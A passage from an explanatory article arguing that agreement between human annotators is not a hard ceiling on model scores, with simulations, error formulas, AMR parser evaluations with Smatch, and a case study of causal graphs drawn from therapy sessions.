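Median human agreement was almost the same in both groups, so the counterexamples don't come only from tasks on which people agreed unusually badly.

Some of the counterexamples are weak. One paper compared human agreement with a system's precision instead of its F1. In another, on detecting lies in court testimony, people did only slightly better than chance. The strongest counterexample is a 2015 competition to extract events and times from clinical notes. A few systems scored higher than the annotators against the final reference, which an adjudicator made. This is a fairer test than comparing the annotators with each other, because it measures people and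 systems against the same person's decisions.

Selecting systems that beat human agreement creates a correlation by itself, so the correlation of 0.81 doesn't show that the 20 results are more than noise, as Boguslav and Cohen argue it does. If we draw pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep only the pairs in which the second is larger, the remaining pairs correlate at 0.5. The counterexamples still refute a claim that such scores never occur, but they don't explain why the scores occur.

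### Two noisy annotators and a model

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to explain why this happens. In the first, each item was a random number *x*, and two annotators independently answered yes with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). Each annotator labelled a different half of 1,000 training items. Richie and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the combined labels and compared its answers with both annotators' answers on 100 new items. They repeated this 100 times.

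The model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators. For an item with *x* = 1, each annotator independently says yes 73 percent of the time, so the two agree 61 percent of the time. The model has learned to always give the likelier answer, yes, so it matches each annotator 73 percent of the time. Because the two annotators followed the same rule, their answers could equally have come from one person answering twice, so a model can agree with people more than they agree with themselves.

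Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by varying four conditions:

- **Annotator bias.** One annotator said yes more readily than the other.
- **Annotator noise.** The annotators followed their own rules more or less consistently.
- **A missing variable.** Both annotators also used a second piece of information that the model never saw.
- **Model noise.** The model either always gave its likelier answer or chose at random according to its estimated probabilities.

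The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. Bias helped the model because it moved the annotators' thresholds apart, and the model learned a threshold between them. The model still had higher agreement when the annotators reached a respectable kappa of 0.61, with a small bias and a missing variable of modest weight.

All eight reversals involved the missing variable, and in seven the model also chose its answers at random. In the eighth, the model always gave its likelier answer, but the annotators were unbiased and very consistent, and they gave the missing variable its greatest weight. Much of their agreement therefore came from information the model didn't have. Richie and colleagues suggest that most older systems were in this position, which would explain why human agreement once looked like a ceiling. The 46 wins don't show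 how often models beat human agreement in practice, because Richie and colleagues chose weights for the missing variable that would produce both outcomes.

### Why independent errors lower human agreement

Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which is 68 percent of the time. A perfect model agrees with each annotator whenever that annotator is right, which is 80 percent of the time. Agreement with the model is higher because only one of the two answers being compared can be wrong.

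The model needn't be perfect. If annotators are right with probability *p* and the model with probability *q*, all independently, then

model–human agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

human–human agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If there are two possible labels, annotators are right with probability *p*, the model is right with probability *q*, and all errors are independent, then the model agrees with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other by (*q* − *p*)(2*p* − 1). When annotators do better than a coin toss, this difference is positive exactly when the model is more accurate than they are. For example, if annotators are right 80 percent of the time and the model is right 90 percent of the time, the model agrees with each annotator 74 percent of the time, and two annotators agree with each other 68 percent of the time.

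The formula also partly supports the argument in the WordNet example. If two people agree on 75 percent of yes-or-no questions, each is right about 85 percent of the time, so a perfect model would score about 85 percent against either of them. With many possible senses, two wrong answers rarely coincide, and the figure is closer to 87 percent. Resnik and Lin were therefore right to doubt a score of 95 percent against one person's tags, but the limit is well above 75 percent. The limit also rises when several people make the reference. If three annotators are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time, so a perfect model would score about 90 percent against it.

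For ratings on a scale, the limit is a square root. Suppose each rating is the true value plus an independent error, with the same error variance for every annotator. The correlation between two annotators is then the true values' share of the total variance:

*r* = V<sub>true</sub> / (V<sub>true</sub> + V<sub>error</sub>)

If two annotators' ratings correlate at *r*, the true values correlate with either annotator's ratings at √*r*, because only one side of that comparison contains error. If *r* is 0.49, a perfect model can reach a correlation of 0.70 with either annotator. The same rule holds for kappa in the yes-or-no example if both answers are equally common. Kappa is 0.36 between the annotators and 0.60 between the perfect model and each of them.

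The simpler version of the ceiling is still taught. *Methods in Annotation and Evaluation* (Titov, 2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, calls the agreement rate "an upper bound (human ceiling)" on accuracy. In one example, a system's judgements of paraphrases correlate with human judgements at 0.64, and the stated upper bound is 0.74, the average correlation between two human judges. If errors are independent, the limit on correlation with one judge would be 0.86, and the system would have about twice as much room for improvement as the stated bound implies.

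### Shared errors

All of these results assume that annotators make different mistakes. If two annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and make exactly the same errors, they agree with each other 100 percent of the time. A perfect model agrees with each of them only 80 percent of the time, so it looks much worse than a person.

Partial overlap between the annotators' errors is enough to remove the model's advantage. When their errors correlate at 0.375, their agreement with each other rises from 68 to 80 percent, which equals the perfect model's agreement with them. At higher correlations, the perfect model falls below human agreement. Correlations of this size are quite plausible when annotators have had the same training or when a sentence misleads most readers. A score below human agreement therefore doesn't show that a model is less accurate than the annotators.

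A second group of annotators can expose some of the errors that the first group shares. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) proposes repeating an annotation project and using a version of kappa to measure agreement between the original and repeated annotations. If one group has picked up a mistake from its training, its members will agree more with each other than with the other group. The comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both groups make.

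### Outputs between the annotators

With structured outputs, a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other without being more accurate than any of them. Annotator A drew the links {1,2,3,4,5} and annotator B drew {1,2,3,6,7,8}, for an F1 of 0.55. If a model draws {1,2,3,4,6}, it shares four links with each annotator, so its F1 is 8/10, or 0.80, against A and 8/11, or 0.73, against B. It scores well because it includes all three links that they agree on and one disputed link from each.

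Other outputs between the two annotators also do well:

| Model's links | F1 against A | F1 against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3}, only the links both drew | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| {1,2,3,4,6} | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8}, every link either drew | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

None of these scores depends on which links are true. If links 4 to 8 are all mistakes, the output in the last row has the highest average even though it contains every mistake that either person made. In the yes-or-no example, higher agreement meant higher accuracy only because the example assumed one right answer and independent errors. The grammar-correction systems that scored above the human average still left obvious errors in place.

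An output's average score against two people can exceed their agreement with each other, but only up to a limit. The limit is easiest to derive for Jaccard similarity, because 1 minus Jaccard is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so a third graph's distances to A and B must add up to at least the distance between A and B. If the two people's Jaccard similarity is J, no output can average more than (1 + J)/2. For A and B, J is 0.38 and the limit is 0.69. The graph with all eight links reaches the limit exactly, scoring 5/8 against A and 6/8 against B.

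A model fitted to several annotators' labels tends towards this middle position, as the model in the simulations did. A language model given only the instructions may or may not do the same, depending on whether it has learned a typical interpretation elsewhere. An individual annotator has no particular reason to be in the middle, so comparing model–human similarity with human–human similarity rewards the model for being typical as well as for being right.

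The same issue arises when the reference is an average. In SimLex-999, a dataset of ratings of how similar two words are, two raters correlate at 0.67 on average, according to the Cambridge Computer Laboratory. One rater correlates with the average of the others at 0.78. The best model listed with a score reached 0.76, which is above the first figure and just below the second. The second is the fairer comparison, because evaluators score models against averaged ratings too. But a model could exceed 0.78, because the single rater's errors lower that figure. By the square-root rule, the average of ten such raters would correlate with the true values at 0.98 if their errors were independent.

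SimLex-999 was created partly because models had matched human agreement on older datasets and seemed to have no room left to improve. Richie and colleagues point out that the older datasets could have remained useful, which would have reduced the need to pay for new annotations.

### What agreement still limits

Agreement between annotators predicts system scores. The two correlated at 0.51 across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected, and at 0.48 across the repetitions of the first simulation by Richie and colleagues. When annotators agree poorly on a task, an evaluator should expect even a good system to score low against any one of them.

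Agreement between annotators also limits how well an evaluation can distinguish between good systems, which was Gale and colleagues' original concern. They cite an experiment in which nine people sorted sentences by the sense of a noun and agreed only 68 percent of the time. A program that ignores context and always picks a word's most frequent sense is right for about 75 percent of ambiguous words. Such unreliable human judgements would make it hard to show that a better program beat this baseline.

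Gale and colleagues therefore chose an easier task, in which five judges decided whether a word had the same sense in two passages. On average, the judges agreed with the majority 96.8 percent of the time. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast with 68 percent, because each judge's own vote counted towards the majority and three of the judges were Gale, Church and Yarowsky. The easier task is still a sensible way to reveal differences between programs, but it measures a different skill.

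The formula for model–human agreement shows how much resolution an evaluator loses. If two models differ in accuracy by some amount, their scores against an annotator differ by only 2*p* − 1 times that amount. Suppose the models are right 90 and 95 percent of the time:

| Annotator is right | Score of the 90% model | Score of the 95% model | Test items needed, compared with a perfect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
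| 100% | 90% | 95% | 1× |
| 80% | 74% | 77% | about 3× |
| 60% | 58% | 59% | about 25× |

The last column assumes that both models answer the same questions. In each row the better model still scores higher, so with enough items an evaluator can identify it even from poor annotations. But if the annotators share errors, a less accurate model that repeats those errors can score higher than a better one, however large the test.

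### Certifying a classifier as better than the average annotator

Scoring above human agreement doesn't prove that a model is more accurate than people, but a stricter comparison can, under certain assumptions. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) derives two bounds for questions with a single correct answer that nobody has observed.

The first is an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy. Two annotators always agree when both are right. If one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. The average accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of the average agreement. When annotators agree 68 percent of the time, their average accuracy is at most 82.5 percent, a little above the true 80 in the example. The strict version of the bound also counts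 each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the bound when there are few annotators.

The second is a lower bound on the model's accuracy, which is the model's agreement with a combined human label, such as a majority vote. It assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. If the lower bound for the model exceeds the upper bound for people, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. Xu and colleagues add a confidence score that depends on the size of the margin and the number of test items. The choice of reference can decide the result. In the running example, the perfect model passes with 90 percent against the majority of three annotators but fails with 80 percent against a single annotator.

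Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results for models from 2020 and earlier. On SNLI, where five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, the strict bound for the average annotator was 90.4 percent. The best model scored 91.9 percent on 10,000 items, with confidence above 99.9 percent. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the best model scored 97.1 percent, above the strict bound of 96.0 percent, but with only 1,821 items the confidence was 62 percent. No model passed when the reviews had five grades instead of two.

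The second assumption is the weak point, because a model trained on people's labels can learn their mistakes. Suppose that one question in five leads three of five annotators to the same wrong answer, a different three each time, and that all other answers are correct. The average annotator is right 88 percent of the time. A model that has learned to answer like the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, but it agrees with the majority label on every question. Its lower bound is therefore 100 percent, while the annotators' strict upper bound is 95 percent, so the method wrongly concludes that the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

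Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on images in which ten crowd workers named the most common colour or shape. The assumptions held, but the models had been trained on computer-generated images rather than the workers' answers, so there was little chance of them learning the workers' mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few known correct answers to test the assumptions on each new task.

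Xu and colleagues suggest splitting a task that allows several labels into yes-or-no questions, and an evaluator could do the same for a graph by asking whether each possible link belongs in it. The bounds would still require each question to have one correct answer, which is doubtful when careful readers disagree about whether to draw a link.

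## Sentence-meaning graphs scored above human agreement

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a notation for writing a sentence's meaning as a graph. By 2022, the best AMR parsers, the programs that produce these graphs, scored as high as estimates of human agreement. But when an experienced annotator checked 800 of the parsers' graphs against the sentences, more than a third misrepresented the meaning. Matching human agreement did not show that the graphs were right, because a comparison between two annotators contains the errors of both.

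### From sentence to score

In an AMR graph, nodes stand for events, people and things, and labelled edges stand for the relations between them. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, set out the modern form of the notation. It ignores grammar, so "The boy ate the apple" and "The apple was eaten by the boy" have the same graph. Mansouri (2025), in *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation*, gives this graph for "He was not present":

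```
(p / present-02
   :polarity -
   :ARG1 (h / he))
```

The variables p and h name the two nodes. "Present-02" is a numbered word sense from PropBank, which lists the senses of verbs and similar words along with their roles. The ARG1 edge connects "present-02" to the person concerned, and the minus sign after "polarity" negates it.

Cai and Knight (2013), in *Smatch*, introduced the standard score for comparing two such graphs. According to ISI's *Evaluation* page, from the institute where both worked, its purpose was to evaluate parsers and to study agreement between annotators. The calculation has three steps:

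1. Write each graph as a set of triples. The graph above has four: (p, instance, present-02), (p, polarity, −), (p, ARG1, h) and (h, instance, he).
2. Find the best mapping between the variables. Another annotator may have called the same nodes x and y, so the scorer looks for the one-to-one pairing of variables that makes the most triples match.
3. Calculate F1, counting each triple as one part.

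The second step is hard for large graphs because the number of possible mappings grows very quickly with graph size. The usual software starts from a random mapping and keeps making the best available change until no change improves the match. It repeats this from several starting points, but can still miss the best mapping. *SMATCH++* (Opitz, 2023) used an exact method on the output of six parsers for 1,371 sentences. Scores rose by at most 0.003, so missing the best mapping hardly matters on ordinary graphs.

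Suppose that one parser leaves out the negation in "He was not present", and another produces the graph for "He was absent".

| Triple in the reference | Graph for "He was present" | Graph for "He was absent" |
|---|---|---|
| p is an instance of present-02 | match | no match |
| p has negative polarity | missing | missing |
| h is the ARG1 of p | match | match |
| h is an instance of he | match | match |
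| F1 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The graph with one missing triple reverses the sentence's meaning, yet it scores far higher than the graph that preserves the meaning. *SEMA* (2019), which proposes a rival measure, points out that Smatch also adds a triple for the root of the graph. This would raise the first score to 0.89. For a sentence with 40 triples, a graph that left out only the negation would still score 0.99.

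Smatch also gives some credit to unrelated graphs. *SEMBLEU* (Song and Gildea, 2019) reports a Smatch score of 0.25 between the graphs for "The girl asked the boy to leave" and "The woman made two pies". The best mapping pairs the girl with the woman and the asking with the making, so edges with the same labels match. *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations* (Zeman and Gamba, 2026) proposes pairing nodes mainly by the words they come from. When 209 English reference graphs, in a notation that extends AMR, were compared with graphs from a simple converter, F1 was 0.25 with this method and 0.32 with Smatch.

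### Two parsers at the level of human agreement

*Better Smatch = Better Parser?* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) studied two parsers built by fine-tuning the language models BART and T5 on AMR graphs. Parsers of this kind scored between 0.82 and 0.84. For human agreement, the paper cites 2013 estimates by Banarescu and colleagues, in which annotators scored 0.83 against a consensus reference on news and 0.79 on web text. Newly trained annotators scored 0.71 against each other on web text.

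None of these figures is an ideal comparison. A single annotator made most of the benchmark's references, so a parser's score resembles agreement between two individuals more than agreement with a consensus. The only estimate of agreement between individuals comes from beginners. The human and parser scores also come from different sentences, and the annotation guidelines have changed since 2013. The parsers had clearly reached the range of human agreement, but it is uncertain whether they exceeded it, or by how much.

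Opitz and Frank ran both parsers on the AMR 3.0 benchmark, which is mostly news and web text, and on the novel *The Little Prince*. They used Smatch to find sentences for which the parsers produced different graphs, and sampled 200 pairs of graphs from each source. An experienced annotator then judged which graph in each pair was better, if either, and whether each graph was an acceptable representation of its sentence. An acceptable graph could contain a very minor deviation in meaning or a slightly odd but permissible interpretation.

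| Text | Parser | Smatch | Acceptable graphs | Preferred (ties split evenly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMR 3.0 | BART | 0.77 | 62% | 100 of 200 |
| AMR 3.0 | T5 | 0.75 | 62% | 100 of 200 |
| *The Little Prince* | BART | 0.74 | 58% | 87 of 200 |
| *The Little Prince* | T5 | 0.74 | 69% | 113 of 200 |

Between 31 and 42 percent of the graphs were therefore unacceptable. The share for all the parsers' output was probably lower, because the sample left out sentences on which the parsers agreed, many of which would have been easy. The Smatch scores in the table also suggest this, since the AMR 3.0 graphs in the sample scored well below the parsers' usual 0.82 to 0.84.

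The ratings also did not match the parsers' Smatch ranking. On AMR 3.0, BART led by two points, but the annotator had no overall preference. On *The Little Prince*, Smatch scores were almost equal, but T5 produced noticeably more acceptable graphs.

When the annotator preferred one graph in a pair, Smatch scored that graph higher 72 percent of the time on *The Little Prince* and 70 percent on AMR 3.0. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, but a crude baseline that only counts shared labels, ignoring how they connect, was right 66 and 68 percent of the time. The best result on AMR 3.0 was 76 percent, from a measure that compares each node together with its surroundings.

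No measure separated acceptable graphs from unacceptable ones well. Opitz and Frank ranked the 400 graphs from each source by score and compared the median ranks of the two groups. With Smatch, the median acceptable graph ranked 42 places higher than the median unacceptable one on *The Little Prince* and 35 places higher on AMR 3.0. The best measure widened those gaps to 48 and 57 places, while ranking by the annotator's own verdicts gave a gap of more than 230.

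Smatch remains useful for detecting large differences in quality. Opitz and Frank also ran 50 sentences through an older parser, which scored more than 20 points below human agreement. Smatch and nearly all the other measures ranked it below the two newer parsers whenever the annotator did.

### Equal weights for unequal errors

Smatch gives every triple the same weight, so a harmless difference can lower the score as much as a serious one. In one sentence from *The Little Prince*, the narrator asks the reader to imagine his amazement when an odd little voice woke him. One parser left out the waking and made the voice the cause of the amazement. Its graph scored 0.88, above all three of the 2013 estimates of human agreement, but the annotator rejected it. For another sentence, the reference used a verb sense meaning to examine something idly, while two parsers used the ordinary sense of "look".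 Their graphs scored only 0.20, but the annotator accepted both.

Some differences between graphs don't affect their meaning. In AMR, an annotator can write a location either as a labelled edge or as a node with its own edges. Opitz rewrote all of a benchmark's references in the longer node form, wherever the guidelines allowed it, and compared them with the originals. They scored 0.739, although each pair of graphs meant the same thing. Annotators and parsers mostly avoid the longer form, so this choice has little effect on ordinary scores.

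Two annotators who both understand a sentence can lose points over such choices. A parser trained on thousands of annotated graphs learns the annotators' usual conventions, so it can match the reference on those choices and still drop a negation or attach an event to the wrong person. This would explain how a parser can score as high as human agreement while making worse errors.

The same thing can happen with the causal graphs of annotators A and B, who drew {1,2,3,4,5} and {1,2,3,6,7,8} and have an F1 of 0.55. Suppose a model draws {1,2,3,4,9}, and the text plainly contradicts link 9. The model scores 0.80 against A and 0.55 against B, and its average of 0.67 is well above the annotators' agreement with each other. Replacing the false link with B's link 6 would not change the score against A, because A drew neither.

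An evaluator could give serious errors more weight. If link 9 counts five times, the model's scores fall to 0.57 and 0.40, and the average of 0.49 is below human agreement. But someone would first have to establish that link 9 is false, because the two references show only that neither annotator drew it, and both could have missed a valid link.

Weighting triples by type requires no such judgement. For example, an evaluator could count every negation five times. The graph for "He was present" would then score 0.55 instead of 0.86 against "He was not present". But the score for "He was absent" would also fall, from 0.57 to 0.36, even though it means the same as "He was not present", because the scorer doesn't treat "absent" as a negation.

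Scoring different kinds of meaning separately avoids having to choose weights. Opitz did this for causes, locations, quantities and time. The best of the six parsers had a Smatch score of 0.815 overall but only 0.478 for causal structures. The low score is a reason for caution when extracting causes, though we'd need to know how well annotators agree on causal structures to tell how much of the shortfall comes from parser errors.

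The study by Opitz and Frank has a similar gap. They didn't have human-made graphs rated for acceptability, so the parsers' 58 to 69 percent can't be compared with a human rate. Annotators make mistakes too, so some of their graphs would surely have failed. The ratings show that a parser can match human agreement and still produce many unacceptable graphs, but they don't measure how much better people would have done.

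### Proposed remedies and their costs

Opitz and Frank recommend averaging Smatch over sentences as well as pooling triples across the whole collection. "The bird sings" produces three triples and "Jon Bon Jovi sings" produces eight, mostly because of the name, so the second sentence counts 2.6 times as much in a pooled score. Names are also mostly easy to get right. The per-sentence average takes no extra work, and on AMR 3.0 it removed BART's two-point lead, in line with the human ratings. On *The Little Prince*, however, it separated the parsers by only 0.01, compared with an 11-point difference in acceptability. Averaging over sentences does not change how much each error counts within a sentence.

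Second, they recommend reporting several measures. This also takes little work, but it doesn't show which measure to trust when their results conflict, and the best measure may change as parsers improve. Song and Gildea tested their own measure, SemBLEU, which compares chains of connected nodes, on four older parsers. It matched human preferences in 81.5 percent of 200 comparisons, compared with 76.5 percent for Smatch. But in its default form, SemBLEU did worse than Smatch on the stronger parsers that Opitz and Frank studied, with 63 percent on *The Little Prince* and 68 percent on AMR 3.0.

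Optimising for one measure can also introduce errors. *AMRs Assemble! Learning to Ensemble with Autoregressive Models for AMR Parsing* (2023) examined systems that combine several parsers' graphs to raise the Smatch score. In one combined graph, a tied vote left two different relations between the same pair of nodes, "premiere" and "movie". One of the relations broke AMR's rules, and none of the original graphs contained this error. The paper questions whether Smatch is a suitable measure of performance once scores exceed 0.83.

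Human ratings of acceptability address the problem most directly, but AMR annotation takes time and experience, which is partly why Opitz and Frank had only one annotator. We therefore don't know how often a second annotator would have called the same graphs acceptable. Song and Gildea had three annotators choose the better of two graphs. All three agreed in 71 percent of cases, which means that any two agreed about 81 percent of the time on average. The parsers in that study were weaker than BART and T5 and further apart in quality, so judgements about BART and T5 may well be less consistent.

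Automatic warnings could direct raters to the graphs most in need of checking. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) had six parsers produce several candidate graphs for each sentence and treated disagreement among the candidates as a sign of uncertainty. They tested whether discarding the most uncertain sentences raised the average quality of the rest. On a scale where 0 is random discarding and 1 is perfect, the best parser averaged only 0.265. Quality was measured as similarity to a single reference graph, so even a perfect warning would flag graphs that differ from the reference, some of which would be acceptable.

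Opitz and Frank also suggest turning a graph back into a sentence and comparing it with the original sentence. This needs no reference, and a missing negation should be obvious in the new sentence. But the generator would have to follow the graph faithfully, because one that produces a more sensible sentence than the graph describes could hide the error.

### Language models and newer estimates of agreement

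General-purpose language models have done poorly at AMR when given only instructions and examples. *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator* (2023) gave GPT-4 five examples and found virtually no fully accurate graphs. The graphs were often too badly formatted for Smatch to run. Kumar and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Qwen3-32B scored 0.12 on AMR 3.0 and Ministral-14B scored 0.09, while specialised parsers scored between 0.77 and 0.845. Since Smatch can give 0.25 to the graphs of two unrelated sentences, scores this low probably reflect badly formed graphs as well as misunderstood sentences.

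Neither model is among the strongest current ones. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from *Scoring Both Directions* (2026), which tested two Anthropic models on a related notation, Minimal Recursion Semantics. The models could turn this notation into sentences but could not reliably produce it. Giving them more examples or letting them reason longer did not close the gap.

Fine-tuning makes a large difference. In *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, Ho (2025) fine-tuned four small models on AMR 3.0, and they scored between 0.779 and 0.804. The best was Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters. The contrast with the much larger Qwen3-32B suggests that much of the score depends on learning the notation and the annotators' conventions. Ho's scores don't measure how many of the graphs a person would accept.

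The practical value of AMR for language models is also in doubt. In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) added AMR graphs to the input of two fine-tuned models on nine tasks, including translation and event extraction. Of 36 comparisons with text alone, only two showed a significant difference, one favoring AMR and the other favoring text alone.

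The 2013 estimates of human agreement for English appear not to have been replaced, but newer figures exist for other languages. In *Spanish Abstract Meaning Representation* (2022), three annotators worked on the same 50 sentences, and their average Smatch scores against each other were 0.83, 0.86 and 0.89. Comparable projects had reported 0.72 to 0.83. If experienced English annotators now agree as well as the Spanish ones did, a parser that scores 0.84 is at the lower end of human agreement rather than above it. Whether they do is uncertain, because the Spanish figures come from only 50 sentences in a different language.

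Repeated annotations are also scarce for AMR's successor, Uniform Meaning Representation, which adds time, certainty and links between sentences. Zeman and Gamba designed their measure partly to show where two annotators disagree, but no doubly annotated data were public, so they demonstrated it on the output of an automatic converter.

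## Causal graphs drawn from therapy sessions

Psychotherapists often begin treatment with a case formulation, an account of what led to a patient's problems and what keeps them going. Some draw it as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. In *InsightFlow*, Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and a language model draw such graphs from the same sessions. An evaluator can compare human–human and model–human similarity on the same material, whereas the AMR estimates of human agreement came from different sentences than the parsers' scores. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's graphs fall within the natural variability of clinicians' graphs, but their results support this for only one half of the sessions.

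### How the clinicians and the model built the graphs

The 46 transcripts average 1,837 words and come from intake sessions, in which a therapist first hears about a patient's problems. Gupta and colleagues split them into two groups of 23. Each group had its own pair of clinicians, A and B, who worked independently.

The graphs follow a standard framework that sorts the factors in a case into five kinds. Presenting problems are the current symptoms, precipitating factors are recent triggers, predisposing factors are long-standing vulnerabilities, and perpetuating factors keep the problems going. Gupta and colleagues left out the fifth kind, protective factors, because patients rarely mention them at intake.

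The clinicians started from the presenting problems and worked backwards to their causes. In an example about addiction, the presenting problems include family conflict and a risk of homelessness. The annotator traces these to heroin use, then traces the heroin use to boredom, absent parents and a nearby drug dealer, and attributes the dealer's presence to a regular route past the patient's home. The clinicians added a link only if the transcript supported it, and removed redundant or spurious links at the end.

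The model was Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. It first listed the factors of each kind. It then received the conversation with one pair of factors at a time and answered whether the first factor caused the second, and every "true" became a link. This procedure had no step for removing a link that a longer chain already implied, so some of the difference between the clinicians' graphs and the model's comes from the instructions.

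### What the four scores compare

Berlingerio, Koutra and colleagues (2012) designed *NetSimile* to compare the shapes of large networks without knowing which node in one corresponds to which node in the other. The calculation has three steps:

1. Describe every node with seven numbers. These are its number of neighbours, the share of its neighbours that are linked to each other (its clustering), the neighbours' averages on both, and three counts of the links and nodes in and around its immediate neighbourhood.
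2. Summarise each of the seven numbers over all nodes by its median, mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. This gives 35 numbers per graph.
3. Add up |*p* − *q*| / (*p* + *q*) over the 35 pairs of numbers, where *p* belongs to one graph and *q* to the other. This sum is the Canberra distance.

Gupta and colleagues report a similarity between 0 and 1, but don't explain how they converted the distance.

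None of the 35 numbers depends on the text in the nodes. A graph in which failing an exam causes insomnia and insomnia causes fatigue has the same shape as one in which divorce causes drinking and drinking causes debt. If a second clinician adds a direct link from the exam to the fatigue, the two graphs of the same patient score as less similar on these numbers than the graphs of the two different patients.

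NetSimile is also poorly suited to small graphs. Berlingerio and colleagues tested it on networks of between 200 and about 139,000 nodes, while the addiction example has nine. The division in the third step makes the score very sensitive to small values. If one graph has no triangles, its mean clustering is 0, and the corresponding term is |0 − *q*| / (0 + *q*) = 1, the largest possible value, whether the other graph has one triangle or twenty. In a graph with nine nodes, a single link can determine whether there are any triangles.

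The other three scores use embeddings of the factors' wording:

- **Edge similarity** matches each link with the most similar link in the other graph and averages the similarities.
- **Node-set similarity** averages the embeddings of all the factors in each graph and compares the two averages.
- **Node-centrality similarity** compares the factors with the most links.

### Results by group

| Sessions | Pair | NetSimile | Edges | Node set | Node centrality |
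|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A and B | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Group 1 | Model and A | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Group 1 | Model and B | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Group 2 | A and B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Group 2 | Model and A | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Group 2 | Model and B | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Pooled | A and B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Pooled | Model and A | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
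| Pooled | Model and B | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

In group 1, the model's NetSimile scores with each clinician are higher than the clinicians' score with each other, and the other measures give mixed or slightly lower results. In group 2, the model's scores with each clinician are lower on all four measures, as are the pooled means.

Gupta and colleagues base their conclusion on NetSimile scores, which they report as 0.38 to 0.46 for the model and 0.37 to 0.53 for the clinicians. But the model's 0.38 is a pooled mean, while its 0.46 comes from group 1 alone. With group means only, the model's range is 0.36 to 0.46, which starts just below the clinicians' lowest value. With pooled means only, the model scores 0.38 and 0.43, both below the clinicians' single value of 0.45.

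The clinicians' range has a more serious problem, because its lower end comes from group 1 and its upper end from group 2, and the groups annotated sessions with different patients. The model scored 0.40 with clinician B in group 2, while the clinicians in that group scored 0.53 with each other. The model's score is inside the range only because the two clinicians in group 1 disagreed more.

Comparing a model's average score with the range of clinicians' scores across sessions can hide a consistent shortfall. Suppose two clinicians' agreement with each other is 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 on three sessions, and a model's average agreement with them is 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55. The model's overall average of 0.40 is within the clinicians' range, yet in every session the model agrees with the clinicians less than they agree with each other.

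The published standard deviations allow a rough check on whether the choice of sessions could explain the results. In group 2, the model's average NetSimile score with the two clinicians is 0.147 lower than the clinicians' score with each other. The standard deviation of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard deviations, so the standard error of this gap is at most about 0.05. The gap is almost three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In group 1, the model's average is 0.057 higher than the clinicians' score, with a standard error of at most 0.042. That difference could be real or due to chance, and only the scores for individual sessions would show which.

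Ambiguous transcripts are also an unlikely explanation for the difference between the groups. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 language models and three people applied the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Where people agreed more, models also agreed more with them, as we'd expect if difficult texts divide everybody. In the therapy data, however, the clinicians' NetSimile score with each other rises by 0.15 from group 1 to group 2, while the model's average score with them falls by 0.05.

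Perhaps the two clinicians in group 2 shared habits that the model lacked. The data can't confirm this, because the groups differed in both clinicians and sessions. For the same reason, the data give little support to Gupta and colleagues' view that the content of a session shapes a graph more than the identity of the annotator does. Nakamura and colleagues studied yes-or-no labels, so the pattern they found may not apply to graphs.

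### Links between every pair of factors

The model's graphs contained 1.06 triangles on average, compared with 0.40 for clinician A and 0.14 for clinician B. Where a clinician drew a chain from one factor through a second to a third, the model often added a direct link from the first to the third. Gupta and colleagues attribute these shortcuts to the method of asking about every pair of factors rather than to clinical error.

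Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, explain why this method adds links even if the answers come from a perfect expert. Suppose smoking damages the lungs and lung damage causes respiratory disease. An expert who hears only "does smoking cause respiratory disease?" should say yes. An evaluator who turns every yes into a link then gets a shortcut that isn't in the true graph. If the expert never hears about the factors in between, the number of extra links is

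extra links = Σ (descendants of *X* − children of *X*), summed over every factor *X*

where the children of a factor are its direct effects and its descendants are all its effects, direct or indirect. In a chain of five factors, the expert says yes ten times, but only four of those links are in the chain. The resulting graph has an F1 of 8/14, or 0.57, although the expert knows everything about the case.

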